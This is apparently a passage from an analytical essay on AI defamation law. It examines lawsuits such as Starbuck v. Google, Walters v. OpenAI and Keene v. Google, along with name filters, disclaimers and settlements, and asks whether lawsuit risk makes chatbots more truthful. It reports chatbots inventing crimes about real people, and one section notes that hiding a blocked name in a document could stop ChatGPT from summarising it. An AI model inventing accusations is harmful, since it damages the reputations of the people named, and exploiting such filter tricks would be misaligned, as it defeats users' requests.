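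The actual malice rule reduces the lawsuit risk from celebrities less than one might expect. Suppose the celebrity's $1 million claim consists of $500,000 in legal fees, $300,000 of bad publicity and a 4% chance of having to pay $5 million, which adds $200,000. If celebrities had to prove only negligence, the developer's chance of losing might be 25%, which would raise the cost of the claim to $2.05 million and the lawsuit risk from $100,000 to $205,000. On these figures, the rule roughly halves the risk. The celebrity still poses a much greater risk than the unknown person because the developer has to pay its lawyers and suffers bad publicity even if it wins.

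The rule also covers people who are not especially famous. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that a Georgia court treated the radio host Mark Walters, who sued OpenAI and lost, as at least a "limited-purpose" public figure. Such a person has joined a public debate and must prove actual malice for statements connected with it. The court reasoned that Walters could use his large audience to answer false statements. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a federal court has put James Keene, whose life inspired a television series, in a similar category. People in this position must meet a public figure's burden of proof, even though they lack a celebrity's power to embarrass a company.

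But a public profile can help with that burden by making it easier to get a company's attention and then show what the company knew.

### Starbuck v. Google

Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Robby Starbuck has run social media campaigns against companies including Walmart and Harley-Davidson. For the purposes of Google's motion to dismiss, both sides agreed that he is a public figure.

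Adams had to take his allegations as true at that stage. By his account, he learned in December 2023 that Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini, was linking him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution when asked. He complained on X, tagging Google's chief executive and a chief scientist, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 he posted again, and a senior director in Google's AI divisions started following him. Two days after that post, the employee wrote that she had tried and failed to help and had resigned. An unknown person would be very unlikely to get this much attention from Google staff by posting on X.

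Starbuck's suit concerns 22 outputs dated between August 14 and October 17, 2025, not Bard's outputs from 2023. The first came two days after the second of his two letters to Google's legal department. Nine describe sexual misconduct, and four place him at the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Others give him a criminal record, accuse him of lying about military service, or involve an ex-wife who does not exist. He is seeking more than $15 million, according to The Daily Record (2025).

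Google argued that Starbuck had not shown publication, because he named nobody who had seen any of the 22 statements. Adams thought Starbuck had alleged enough. Starbuck said that his children and colleagues had received the statements, and that two people had asked him about things they had read on Google's AI. One was a woman whose mothers' group was deciding whether to support his business causes. He also relied on a chatbot response that said it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was relying on a chatbot he had called a habitual source of falsehoods. Adams replied that it was at least possible that the chatbot kept count and that its figure was correct.

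This is the least convincing part of the ruling. Chatbots don't ordinarily have access to records of what they have told other users, and a chatbot that made up an ex-wife could also have made up a seven-digit number. Volokh made a similar point when Starbuck filed the suit, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025). He called the chatbot's supposed admissions "red herrings" and doubted that they were evidence of anything. He took much more seriously the allegation that Google had carried on after its lawyers knew of the problem.

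Adams relied partly on that allegation when she considered actual malice. She wrote that the letters might have identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible for the chatbot's output, who then did nothing. She rejected Google's argument that telling its lawyers was not enough, because many people help to manage an AI product and the legal department might be among them. She also gave some weight to the posts on X, to the claim that the chatbot made up its sources, and to its "admission" that Google had deliberately built it to harm political opponents. Google pointed out that it warns users about errors, but the court had no evidence of which warnings users had seen.

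Google also argued that Starbuck had not alleged the kind of harm that the law requires in Tennessee, where he lives. Tennessee courts do not presume that a false accusation causes damage, but they accept emotional distress as harm. Starbuck had described fears for his family's safety and a history of death threats, so the claim survived under Tennessee law as well as Delaware law.

The ruling leaves the hardest questions open. Adams didn't decide whether an AI's output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for this motion that it can. She also didn't decide what effect warnings have or whose state of mind counts. Starbuck still has to prove that other people saw the statements, and his lawyer conceded that the two people who approached him would probably have to be named and questioned. Delaware's rules also make it easy to get this far. Volokh and Bambauer describe them as unusually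 permissive, and a federal court would have asked whether the claim was plausible.

The most important open question for premise 2 is what the two letters say, which is unknown because neither side gave them to the court. A letter about one made-up crime might count as notice of every false claim the chatbot later makes up about the same person. Google would then have to take care with everything its chatbot says about Starbuck. If the letter counts only for the crimes it lists, Google could stop the chatbot from repeating those and still lack actual malice when it makes up a new one. Either way, the rule would protect only people who had discovered the false claims about them and written to Google.

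### Wolf River Electric v. Google

A false statement about an ordinary business can create more legal risk than one about a celebrity. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that in late 2024, sales staff at Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. Former customers said they had searched Google and read that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but the attorney general had never sued it.

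Wolf River sued in March 2025, alleging that Google's AI Overview, the summary above search results, cited many sources for the accusation, none of which contained it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the complaint's account of one customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the story was false. Volokh considers this case considerably stronger than some earlier ones because the company appears to be a private figure and to have evidence of financial loss.

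How much the company lost is less clear. A letter sent with the complaint put the damage in 2024 at $24.7 million, but by June 2025 the company's estimate for the case was $110 million to $210 million. A contract cancelled because of an AI summary is good evidence that the summary did harm, but it doesn't establish a loss that large.

The only significant ruling so far is about which court should hear the case. Google tried to move it to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to the Minnesota courts because Google had missed the 30-day deadline. No ruling on whether Google defamed the company has appeared since.

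Wolf River differs from Starbuck in two ways that matter for premise 2. Wolf River found out about the false statements because it tracks its sales and could ask customers why they had left, whereas a rejected job applicant seldom gets an honest reason. It will also probably have to prove only negligence, so the court may look at how much care Google takes to prevent false statements in general. Quinn Emanuel expects developers in such cases to argue in their defense that their safeguards match the rest of the industry's. Such cases could therefore give developers a reason to make general improvements, but only up to the industry's own standard.

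### Who has sued so far

*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reports nine American defamation suits over AI output by June 2026. Sergii Grybniak, who had sold digital tokens to nearly 200 investors, filed the two newest. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had accused him of fraud and of failing to register the sale. A court ruled against him on registration but left the fraud allegations undecided, and he then settled without admitting or denying them. AI tools from Google and X told users that a court had held him responsible for fraud or deception.

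Newspapers often face suits over this kind of overstatement. The earlier AI cases mostly involved invention or, in one instance, mistaken identity. Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft* describes how the search engine Bing merged Jeffery Battle, an Air Force veteran, with Jeffrey Battle, one of a group of Americans who tried to join the Taliban. The veteran sued for $25 million, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*.

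The table covers eight American suits, counting Grybniak's as two, and one German case. Two medium-sized publishers brought the German case (UTS, 2026), and Google is contesting the ruling (So, 2026).

| Plaintiff | Defendant | False statement | Outcome or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Walters, radio host | OpenAI | Faced a lawsuit for embezzlement | OpenAI won in 2025 |
| Jeffery Battle, aerospace educator | Microsoft | Was a convicted terrorist | Sent to arbitration in 2024 |
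| Robby Starbuck, activist | Meta | Took part in the Capitol riot | Settled in 2025 |
| Robby Starbuck | Google | Committed sexual assault and other offences | Allowed to proceed in July 2026 |
| Wolf River Electric, solar installer | Google | Faced a suit from the state attorney general | Pending in Minnesota |
| James Keene, author and subject of a TV series | Google | Was serving a life sentence for murder | Proceeding in part; complaint amended in October 2026 |
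| Sergii Grybniak, token seller (two suits) | Google and X | Lost a fraud case in court | Filed by June 2026 |
| Two publishers in Munich | Google | Had links to scams | Temporary injunction against Google |

None of these plaintiffs is widely known. Walters, Starbuck and Keene have some public following, but the other five are an educator, a businessman and three ordinary companies. Every case in the table involves a false claim about a crime, a fraud or some other serious wrongdoing, and none is over a minor error such as a wrong birthday or a job the plaintiff never had. The plaintiffs are therefore less famous than the usual version of the argument suggests, but the falsehoods are just as unrepresentative.

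The way models learn may help explain why celebrities are missing from the plaintiffs. Kalai and colleagues showed that a model is most likely to make errors about facts that appear only once in its training text. The main facts of a film star's life appear thousands of times. Someone like Keene is well known enough for strangers to ask about, but the training text may contain too little about him for the model to answer reliably. If so, people of middling fame should be overrepresented among plaintiffs, although eight plaintiffs are far too few to test this.

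The table also leaves out everyone whose complaint never became a public case, so it can show what kinds of falsehood lead to lawsuits but not whom chatbots most often defame. A celebrity's lawyer may get a falsehood removed with a phone call or settle in private, so the table may understate the role of fame. It may also undercount unknown people, who may never find out about a falsehood or may be unable to afford a lawyer. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) includes the Australian mayor Brian Hood among the real-world cases, but Hood threatened to sue OpenAI and then dropped the matter. A Norwegian whom ChatGPT had accused of murdering his children went to a data-protection regulator instead of suing.

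### Law beyond defamation

Even if defamation law is narrow, premise 2 would be wrong if other branches of law made most false statements expensive.

False health advice is the best example. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor has accused ChatGPT of giving him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says the advice led him to delay seeking care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs. The false statement is easier to discover here than in defamation because the injured person is the user, who has read it and may still have the conversation. It is harder to prove that the advice caused the injury.

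For such cases, the formula must also include the chance that the falsehood injures someone. Suppose that one wrong drug dose in 10,000 causes a serious injury, half of the injured people trace it to the chatbot, a fifth of those sue, and each suit costs $2 million. A wrong dose then carries a lawsuit risk of $20. That is even less than the risk from the accusation against an unknown person, but the developer cannot tell which wrong dose will lead to a suit. As with random tax audits, the safest response to this uncertainty is to reduce errors generally. Within medicine, lawsuits may therefore encourage accuracy in a way that defamation suits do not.

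State governments can sue even if no injured person does. Hooker's *State sues big tech giant claiming it hawked harmful product* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for negligence and under product liability law, which makes companies pay for harm from defective products. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California sued in November over allegedly deceptive safety claims and also called the company a public nuisance.

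Suits like these could cost a company a great deal without making its chatbot more truthful. California's deception claim concerns OpenAI's own statements about safety, and a company can address that kind of claim by changing its advertising. Consumer protection law would apply to ordinary errors if a developer advertised a particular level of accuracy and its model fell short. Even a wrong treaty date could then be evidence. But a developer can avoid that risk most easily by not promising any particular level of accuracy.

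Product liability mainly covers physical injury and property damage, so a person who only loses money through a wrong answer usually needs a different legal claim. Courts have also been reluctant to treat the information in a book as a product, as in the mushroom case described earlier, and a chatbot's developer may be able to use the same defence.

A few more false statements create a risk of being sued under trademark law. Quinn Emanuel report that the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and others have sued AI companies for attributing made-up material to them, which the plaintiffs say damages their brands. A developer therefore runs this risk if its model attributes an invented quotation to the New York Times, but not if the model attributes it to a diarist who died long ago.

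Sometimes the user, rather than the developer, faces the legal consequences of a chatbot's false statement. Reason's *Large Libel Models*, a list of posts about AI and the law, includes one about a Colorado lawyer who relied on ChatGPT to find precedents and cited cases that did not exist. Courts hold lawyers responsible for what they file, whatever its source. Quinn Emanuel expects fault to be easier to prove against users who republish a chatbot's falsehood, since the saved conversation may show that they had reason to doubt it. Rules like these encourage users to check answers but give developers little direct reason to improve them.

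### Falsehoods that cost developers almost nothing

Premise 2 is right apart from its emphasis on celebrities. Lawsuit risk comes mainly from serious accusations against identifiable people and businesses, and to some extent from advice that injures users. Nobody has measured what share of a chatbot's errors creates this risk, but many kinds do not, including wrong dates, misreported experiments, false statistics about immigrants or teenagers, and false claims that a dead person committed a crime or that a living person won an award. Nor do the small inaccuracies and oversimplifications that worry Wachter and colleagues.

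Some of these errors do measurable damage, but each user loses too little to sue. If a chatbot misstates a tax rule and 10,000 people lose $50 each, the total loss is $500,000, but no single user would hire a lawyer over $50. American law allows class actions for small losses like these, but a court may not accept the users as one class because they ask different questions and get different answers. Terms of use can also require users to arbitrate individually.

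Much the same is true of the job applicant whose prospective employer read about a theft that never happened. A jury might award a large sum for an invented crime that ended someone's career, but the developer will pay nothing if the applicant never learns of the false statement.

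## Ways to lower lawsuit risk without a more truthful model

A developer can lower every number in the lawsuit-risk formula without retraining its model. If software blocks a chatbot's false accusation, the person accused won't discover it. Warnings to users make a claim harder to win, and settling a claim ends it before legal fees and publicity grow. Premise 3 depends on how much these methods cost and how well they work, while premise 1 depends on why developers use them.

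### Name filters

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that typing the name David Mayer anywhere in a message produced an error and ended the conversation. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that this happened even if a user spelled the name backwards and asked ChatGPT to read it from right to left. People soon found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

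An Ars Technica report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, traces the errors to a hard-coded filter that checks the model's output before the user receives it. If ChatGPT had already started to answer, the text on the screen disappeared. The filter worked only in the ChatGPT app, so programmers who used OpenAI's models through its API, which other companies use to build their products, could still get answers containing any of the six names.

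This filter is close to ideal for a developer worried about lawsuits. Adding a name to a list costs almost nothing, and nobody can sue over a sentence that no user receives. The app also becomes very slightly more truthful, since it no longer asserts falsehoods about six people. But the filter doesn't change the model, so if another company used the API to build a tool for checking job applicants, that tool could still produce the false accusation. The applicant would be less likely to find out about it than if it appeared in an app that anyone can try.

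When a filter blocks a name, users lose true statements along with false ones. Turley and Zittrain are well-known law professors, and a student could not ask ChatGPT about their work or paste in an article that mentioned them. The filter also blocked every David Mayer. After OpenAI unblocked the name, Entrepreneur asked about it again, and ChatGPT replied that it could refer to several people. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 855* mentions the effect on people who share a blocked name and a possible security problem. For instance, someone could hide a blocked name in a document to stop ChatGPT from summarising it.

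Entrepreneur found that the other five names still caused errors after OpenAI had fixed Mayer's. OpenAI would not discuss individual cases, so outsiders can only learn which names it blocks by trying them. It is unclear whether any of the five is still blocked.

### Defamation complaints or privacy requests?

Hood's case is the best documented. In 2023 ChatGPT told users that Hood, an Australian mayor, was among those found guilty in a bribery case involving a subsidiary of Australia's central bank. Fortune (2023) reported that he had worked at the subsidiary but that, according to his lawyers, he had reported the bribes and nobody had charged him. Hood threatened to sue. About a month later, a Techdirt reader noticed that ChatGPT stopped working when his name came up, according to the site's article *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*. Willison (2024) writes in *Certain names make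 ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* that Hood settled with OpenAI out of court, although in other accounts he dropped the matter.

Turley also complained publicly in the spring of 2023. ChatGPT had made up a sexual harassment claim against him, set it on a trip that never took place, and cited a Washington Post article that does not exist. But Turley told 404 Media that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him.

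An OpenAI spokesman told the New York Times, in a story kept by the AI Incident Database, that ChatGPT may withhold information about people "to protect their privacy", and the company said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake. The privacy explanation fits Scorza well, since he is an Italian data-protection expert who had described on X how to use European law to make OpenAI delete its data about him. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains how people can ask the company to keep personal information out of the chatbot's answers, for example because it is inaccurate.

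Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica report, maintains that the filter dates from April 2023, after a settlement with Hood, and that OpenAI has never disputed this. Techdirt regards his account as speculation. The timing supports Edwards's account of Hood, but OpenAI could have built the filter for Hood and later added more names for other reasons. Neither explanation accounts for Faber, or for Zittrain, who had made no complaint and did not know why his name caused an error in ChatGPT. 404 Media tested a third theory, that the filter covered authors whose work the New York Times cites in its copyright suit against OpenAI, but other such authors' names caused no error.

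That leaves one fairly clear case of a filter that followed a defamation threat (Hood), one weaker case (Turley) and one probable privacy request (Scorza). The reason for a filter hardly matters for premise 3, because the filter works the same way regardless. It matters more for premise 1, because a filter also satisfies someone who wants a chatbot to say nothing about them, and a filter added for that reason is no evidence that OpenAI feared a defamation suit.

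Techdirt suspects that blocking names is the cheapest way to avoid nuisance threats but doubts that it can scale. If it can't, the limit is probably customers' patience rather than the developer's costs. A list of 10,000 names would make ChatGPT useless for much of the news, whereas the list of six was in place for over a year before users drew public attention to it.

### Blocking one falsehood at a time

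In his 2023 article on AI and libel, Volokh argued that a developer that learns its chatbot has made a specific false accusation should have to take reasonable steps to block it. He calls this "notice-and-blocking". Websites often remove a user's post after a complaint, but a chatbot's answer does not exist until somebody asks for it, so the developer has to recognise the accusation in future answers and block it there.

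The hard part is deciding how much to block. In an invented example, a chatbot gives 1,000 answers about a man who once went to prison for selling marijuana. It falsely calls him a murderer in 100 of them, using the wording he complained about in 60 and other words in 40. The other 900 answers are true, and 90 of those mention his drug conviction.

| What the filter blocks | False answers still shown | True answers lost |
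|---|---|---|
| Only the wording in the complaint | 40 | 0 |
| Any answer that links him to a crime | 0 | 90 |
| Any answer that contains his name | 0 | 900 |

The narrowest filter leaves the developer at risk, and OpenAI used the broadest. A developer could instead have a second model check whether each answer repeats the accusation in any form. This would block fewer true answers than the broadest filter, but it takes computing power and the second model will sometimes be wrong. With any of these methods, the first model still falsely accuses other people of crimes as often as before.

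The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* warns that companies facing unpredictable juries and huge legal costs would limit their models' output, or at least output that names real people, so users would lose accurate information too. A reporter can check a story about a private person with extra care and write more freely about a senator. Volokh doubts that an AI system can reliably tell private people from public figures, so precautions meant to protect private people might also soften its answers about public figures.

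John Goldberg, a Harvard expert on the law of civil wrongs, expects less liability than Volokh does. In a review reprinted in Volokh's *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, he agrees that a person who can prove that an invented accusation cost them a job would have a strong claim. But he thinks someone who hears from a friend that a chatbot defames them, and doesn't know who else has seen the answer, would struggle to show that the falsehood caused any loss. A prominent warning might make judges and some juries more sceptical of such a claim.

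People in the second position are probably far more common. If Goldberg is right, a developer can often ignore an ordinary person's complaint at little risk, which costs less than any filter. Weaker claims give a developer less reason to make any fix, general or not.

A narrow fix can still do a lot of good for the person concerned. UTS recounts that in 2025, Google's AI summaries identified a Sydney newspaper's illustrator as the alleged murderer of a three-year-old who had disappeared in 1970. The illustrator had only drawn the picture for a story about the case, which the newspaper printed with both the illustrator's and the suspect's names. Google quickly corrected the error. But newspapers often print illustrators' names next to those of suspects, and correcting one mix-up doesn't prevent others.

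### *Keene v. Google*

James Keene's suit tests what happens after repeated complaints, though so far only his side is public in any detail. Keene went to prison for a drug offence and worked there as an undercover informant for the FBI, befriending a suspected serial killer who was serving a life sentence. According to Bot Mutiny, he alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews told users that Keene was serving life without parole, citing a Wikipedia article that did not say so. He alleges that they later told users the sentence was for murdering three women.

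Keene says he complained to Google twice that May and again after another false statement on June 27, and that Google apologised privately for an "unknown error" by its AI. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let part of his case go ahead. Keene then filed an amended complaint in October with a list of newer statements:

- On June 15, 2026, an Overview again had him serving life without parole, this time in Butner, North Carolina.
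- On July 8 he was a "successful drug/gun dealer".
- On September 27 he was a "former drug-dealing kingpin".
- On September 28 he had received ten years in 1996 for a conspiracy involving marijuana and weapons.

Keene denies that he ever sold guns, faced a weapons charge or was a kingpin. He asks for at least $2.5 million on the first page of the complaint but "$250.000.000" later on, which would be a hundred times as much if the full stops are meant to be commas.

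If the allegations are true, the claim about a life sentence reappeared more than a year after Google first heard about it, along with new accusations. What Google did in between is not public. It may have only apologised, or it may have fixed the answer to one search while other searches kept producing the same story.

The model probably confuses Keene with the killer he befriended because almost everything written about Keene also discusses the killer. It could make this mistake in many different sentences, so blocking one of them is unlikely to solve the problem. The dependable fix would be a model that keeps track of which facts belong to which person, which would also help many people besides Keene.

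This is a problem for premise 3, which holds only if the cheap fix works. If a narrow block fails, a plaintiff can prove that the developer knew about the problem, and a general fix becomes more attractive. But Google could stop showing AI Overviews for any search that includes Keene's name. That would be cheap, and most people searching for him would lose only a summary and still see the ordinary results.

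### Warnings and *Walters v. OpenAI*

OpenAI won the first American libel case about a chatbot's output that reached a judgment, even though the output was false. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a gun-rights website and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, asked ChatGPT about a legal complaint the foundation had filed. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reports that the chatbot accurately summarised the passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link to the complaint, it made up a summary accusing the radio host Mark Walters of financial misconduct, though the real complaint did not mention him.

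Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three grounds. The first was that the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT might produce inaccurate statements about real people, Riehl had seen it give "flat-out fictional responses" before, and he soon recognised this one as false. Cason wrote that this ground alone was enough to decide the case.

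The second ground was fault. Cason found that OpenAI had taken reasonable care by working to reduce hallucination and repeatedly warning users about it. The law firm Benesch quotes OpenAI's expert as testifying that the company "leads the AI industry" in trying to avoid such mistakes. Walters argued that simply releasing a chatbot known to produce falsehoods was negligent. As Loeb & Loeb explain, Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, which means liability regardless of how careful the company had been. The third ground was damages, since Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss.

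The first ground gives developers a very easy defence, because they can add a one-line warning without changing any answers. Users do benefit somewhat, as Riehl did when he checked the output and did not publish it. But a warning attached to every answer doesn't show which ones are false. If 50 answers in 1,000 are wrong, a user who takes the warning seriously has to check all 1,000. If the chatbot instead marked 100 answers as doubtful, including 40 of the wrong ones, the user could find most of the errors with a tenth of the work. That would require a model that can detect which of its answers are likely to be wrong, and a developer who relies on a blanket warning doesn't have to build one.

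The second ground is more encouraging for people who hope lawsuits will make models truthful, because it gives developers an incentive to reduce hallucination in general rather than just fix false output about Walters. It is less certain how strong that incentive is, because Cason relied on the warnings and the technical work together and did not say whether either would have been enough alone. The standard also compares developers with the rest of the industry, which limits how much they must improve, as it might in Wolf River's case.

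Other courts may not follow a Georgia trial court, and the facts were unusually good for OpenAI. Riehl knew ChatGPT could be wrong, but a first-time user might have believed it. Volokh, in a post listed by Reason, argues that a statement can be defamatory even when readers know it carries a considerable risk of being wrong. People act on rumours they only half believe, and an employer with twenty applicants may reject one who might have stolen something.

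Google has tried the same defence for its AI Overviews. Law360's *Google* (2026) reports that in January the company told a federal judge in Illinois that, given its disclaimers, ordinary users would not believe the Overviews conveyed facts. In Keene's suit, according to Bot Mutiny, Google pointed to a notice that AI "may include mistakes" and described the Overviews as starting points for research. Durkin did not reject the argument outright but held that it was too early to dismiss the case, since the parties disagreed over whether a disclaimer had appeared at all.

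This defence seems odd coming from a search company, whose customers use the product to find things out. If nobody believed AI Overviews, Google would have little reason to put them at the top of the page.

### The Munich ruling

A German court has rejected the disclaimer defence in the case of the two Munich publishers. When people searched for the companies' names with the word "scam", Google's AI Overview linked the publishers to fraudulent schemes and subscription traps. One of its sources was a law firm's warning about a different company. Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026) reports that the publishers sent Google a cease-and-desist letter earlier in the year and that Google did not correct the claims.

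Google argued that it was passing on other people's content. Under European law, a search engine that only lists other people's pages is protected unless it learns of an obvious violation and fails to act. The court answered that an AI Overview does more than list links because it makes "independent, new, and substantive statements", which only Google can correct. According to PC Gamer, Google also argued that most users know not to trust AI answers blindly. The court held that a notice telling users to check the answer did not protect the company.

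On June 12, 2026, the court ordered Google to stop spreading the false claims about the two publishers and to pay 80% of the legal costs. The injunction is temporary. Google told reporters it would appeal, and MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported the challenge three days after the decision. PC Gamer describes the case as concluded, which seems to be a mistake.

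If the ruling stands, a warning will no longer be enough to protect a developer in a German case like this one. The developer will also be responsible for its summaries from the start, not only after someone complains. Both changes make it riskier to publish unreliable summaries about people and companies, which strengthens the case for preventing errors in advance.

The order is much narrower than the reasoning. It covers what Google publishes about two companies, and Google can comply by turning off AI Overviews for searches that include their names. So a court can reject one cheap method and still leave a developer free to use another. Whether Google would go further depends on how many more plaintiffs it expects. An injunction and most of the costs of a short case are trivial for Google if two publishers sue, but not if 10,000 companies do.

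### Settling, withdrawing and lobbying

A developer can also end a dispute by giving the plaintiff something of value without improving its model. Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 after its AI falsely claimed that he had taken part in the Capitol riot. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, publicly apologised to him and conceded that an earlier fix had not dealt with the underlying problem. They settled in August, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political and ideological bias in its AI.

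Meta said at the time that it had made great progress on accuracy, but it published no measurements with the settlement, so the effect on truthfulness is unknown. In principle a settlement can do more than a court order because the parties can agree on any change, so a plaintiff could insist on a model that is more careful about everyone. But plaintiffs bargain for what matters to them. Starbuck's advisory work concerns political bias, which only partly overlaps with truthfulness, and someone who had sued over an invented malpractice judgment would presumably have asked for something else.

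Having more money also makes lawsuits less of a risk. Volokh expected OpenAI to be able to afford the best lawyers, insurance against libel claims and the occasional verdict, while smaller rivals might not be able to get insurance at all. A rich developer can therefore treat some lawsuits as a running cost. The same sums would be far harder for a start-up to pay, even if its model were more truthful.

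Withdrawing a product lowers the risk even further. In the autumn of 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wrote to Google's chief executive that Gemma, a model Google offers to developers, had made up an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where anyone with an account could try it. Google said non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there, a use it had never intended. Developers could still use the model through the API.

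The result resembles a name filter on a larger scale. The model was still as likely to invent the accusation, but Google had reduced the number of people who could easily see it do so. Everyone who had used Gemma in AI Studio lost that access, including those who never asked about a living person. The decision is defensible, because a small model built for programmers is a poor source of facts and keeping the general public away from it prevents real errors. But Blackburn had not sued. A senator can embarrass a company or summon its executives to a hearing, and her complaint took effect faster than most lawsuits. Political pressure favours prominent people even more than defamation law does, because it does not require them to prove anything.

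Finally, developers can try to change the law. Goldberg recalls that in the 1990s "only a whiff" of liability was enough for the technology industry to get Section 230 from Congress. He thinks a few court decisions against AI companies could well lead to a similar statute for them, and he worries more about too little liability than too much. Such immunity would bring lawsuit risk close to zero for every developer without any change to their models.

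### Whether developers act on lawsuit risk

Premise 1 is about companies' motives, which they seldom publish. An alternative is to look at what organisations do after an AI system causes trouble. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries, each represented by one news article, from three databases of AI incidents. They used a language model to extract the responses reported in each article and sort them into 32 types, with up to five labels per entry. The model found no response for 2,803 entries, and a technical fault removed nine more, leaving 6,893.

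The most common labels were investigations of the incident (2,250) and reports about it (2,163), while actions by courts and law enforcement came to 1,635. Depending on the database, 34% to 45% of the classified entries included some legal or regulatory action, and 20% to 25% included a restriction or withdrawal of the system. Only 3% to 4% included an outright denial or refusal to act, which Popchanovska and colleagues consider an underestimate because news outlets rarely report silence.

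In these figures, legal action often accompanies publicly reported AI failures, but they are weak evidence for premise 1. The study covers all kinds of AI, from facial recognition to YouTube recommendations, and its legal category includes actions taken against a company, such as filing a suit, as well as prosecutions of people who misused a system. A lawsuit and a withdrawal in the same article may be unrelated. The classification also depends on judgement, and two people who labelled the same 300 entries chose identical sets of labels for only 81.

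In 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data after a breach exposed conversations and payment details. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, fixed several of the violations and then restored the service, though it said it believed it complied with the law. The order clearly caused these changes, but the immediate problem was a data breach, not a false statement. The table compares this case with the others in which a developer changed something.

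| What the developer did | What came before | The developer's explanation | Evidence of a legal motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy | Regulator's order | It was responding to the order | Documented |
| OpenAI set up a procedure for removing personal data | Privacy laws | Some laws give people this right | Documented |
| Meta made Starbuck an adviser | Defamation suit | Reducing bias in its AI | Documented in part, as the role came with the settlement |
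| OpenAI blocked Brian Hood's name | Threat of a defamation suit | Privacy, in general terms | Inferred, mainly from the timing |
| OpenAI blocked Jonathan Turley's name | Public complaint, no suit | Privacy, in general terms | Inferred, and weaker |
| Google removed Gemma from AI Studio | Senator's letter | The wrong people were using it | Inferred, and political more than legal |

These cases are good evidence for the weak form of Premise 1, that developers respond to legal demands. Sometimes they respond within days. None of the cases establishes the stronger form, that lawsuit risk shapes how developers train their models and what their researchers work on. Even in Hood's case, OpenAI had another reason to act, since an international news story about a chatbot defaming a whistleblower is bad for business whether or not he sues.

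The public record probably also exaggerates how often developers lower lawsuit risk without making their models more truthful. Popchanovska and colleagues point out that companies usually keep retraining and other engineering work private, whereas lawsuits and settlements make the news. Outsiders discovered OpenAI's name filter because it broke conversations with an error message. If OpenAI had instead responded to Hood's threat by retraining its models to be more careful about accusing people of crimes, outsiders would have had no such message to notice.

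## What happens to false statements nobody sues over

According to premise 4, developers work on the errors that someone could sue over, while other falsehoods stay as they were or increase. This could mean three things. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 historical dates wrong, and its next version would get 60 wrong if nobody could sue an AI company. If the risk of lawsuits doesn't affect the work on historical dates, the next version still gets 60 wrong. If it slows that work, the next version might get 80 wrong, and if it draws enough effort away from that work, 120.

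Only the last outcome would appear as an increase in published error rates. The other two, 60 and 80, both look like progress, and nobody can tell which has occurred without knowing what the developer would have done otherwise. The first outcome supports only a mild complaint against lawsuits, since they did not make the history answers worse.

The stronger versions are hard to combine with premise 3. A name filter takes almost no effort, so a developer that uses filters to avoid lawsuits still has nearly all its researchers free for other work. Lawsuits can divert much effort from history only if the developer chooses a fix that takes a lot of work and helps only with people, such as a long training run on biographies. The argument from diverted effort therefore gets weaker as lawsuits become easier to avoid.

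### Errors about nobody in particular

AA-Omniscience, a test run by the model-comparison firm Artificial Analysis, gives the most current figures on general factual error. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). They include what the heating value of coal coke is, to one decimal place, and which JavaScript error a certain command produces. Nobody could sue over a wrong answer to either, so the test is a fair measure of the errors that premise 4 is about.

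The model cannot search the web. Its instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted, and Artificial Analysis calculates:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

This hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers falsely, out of those it does not answer correctly. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gives false answers to the other ten has a hallucination rate of 100%, though only 10% of its answers are false.

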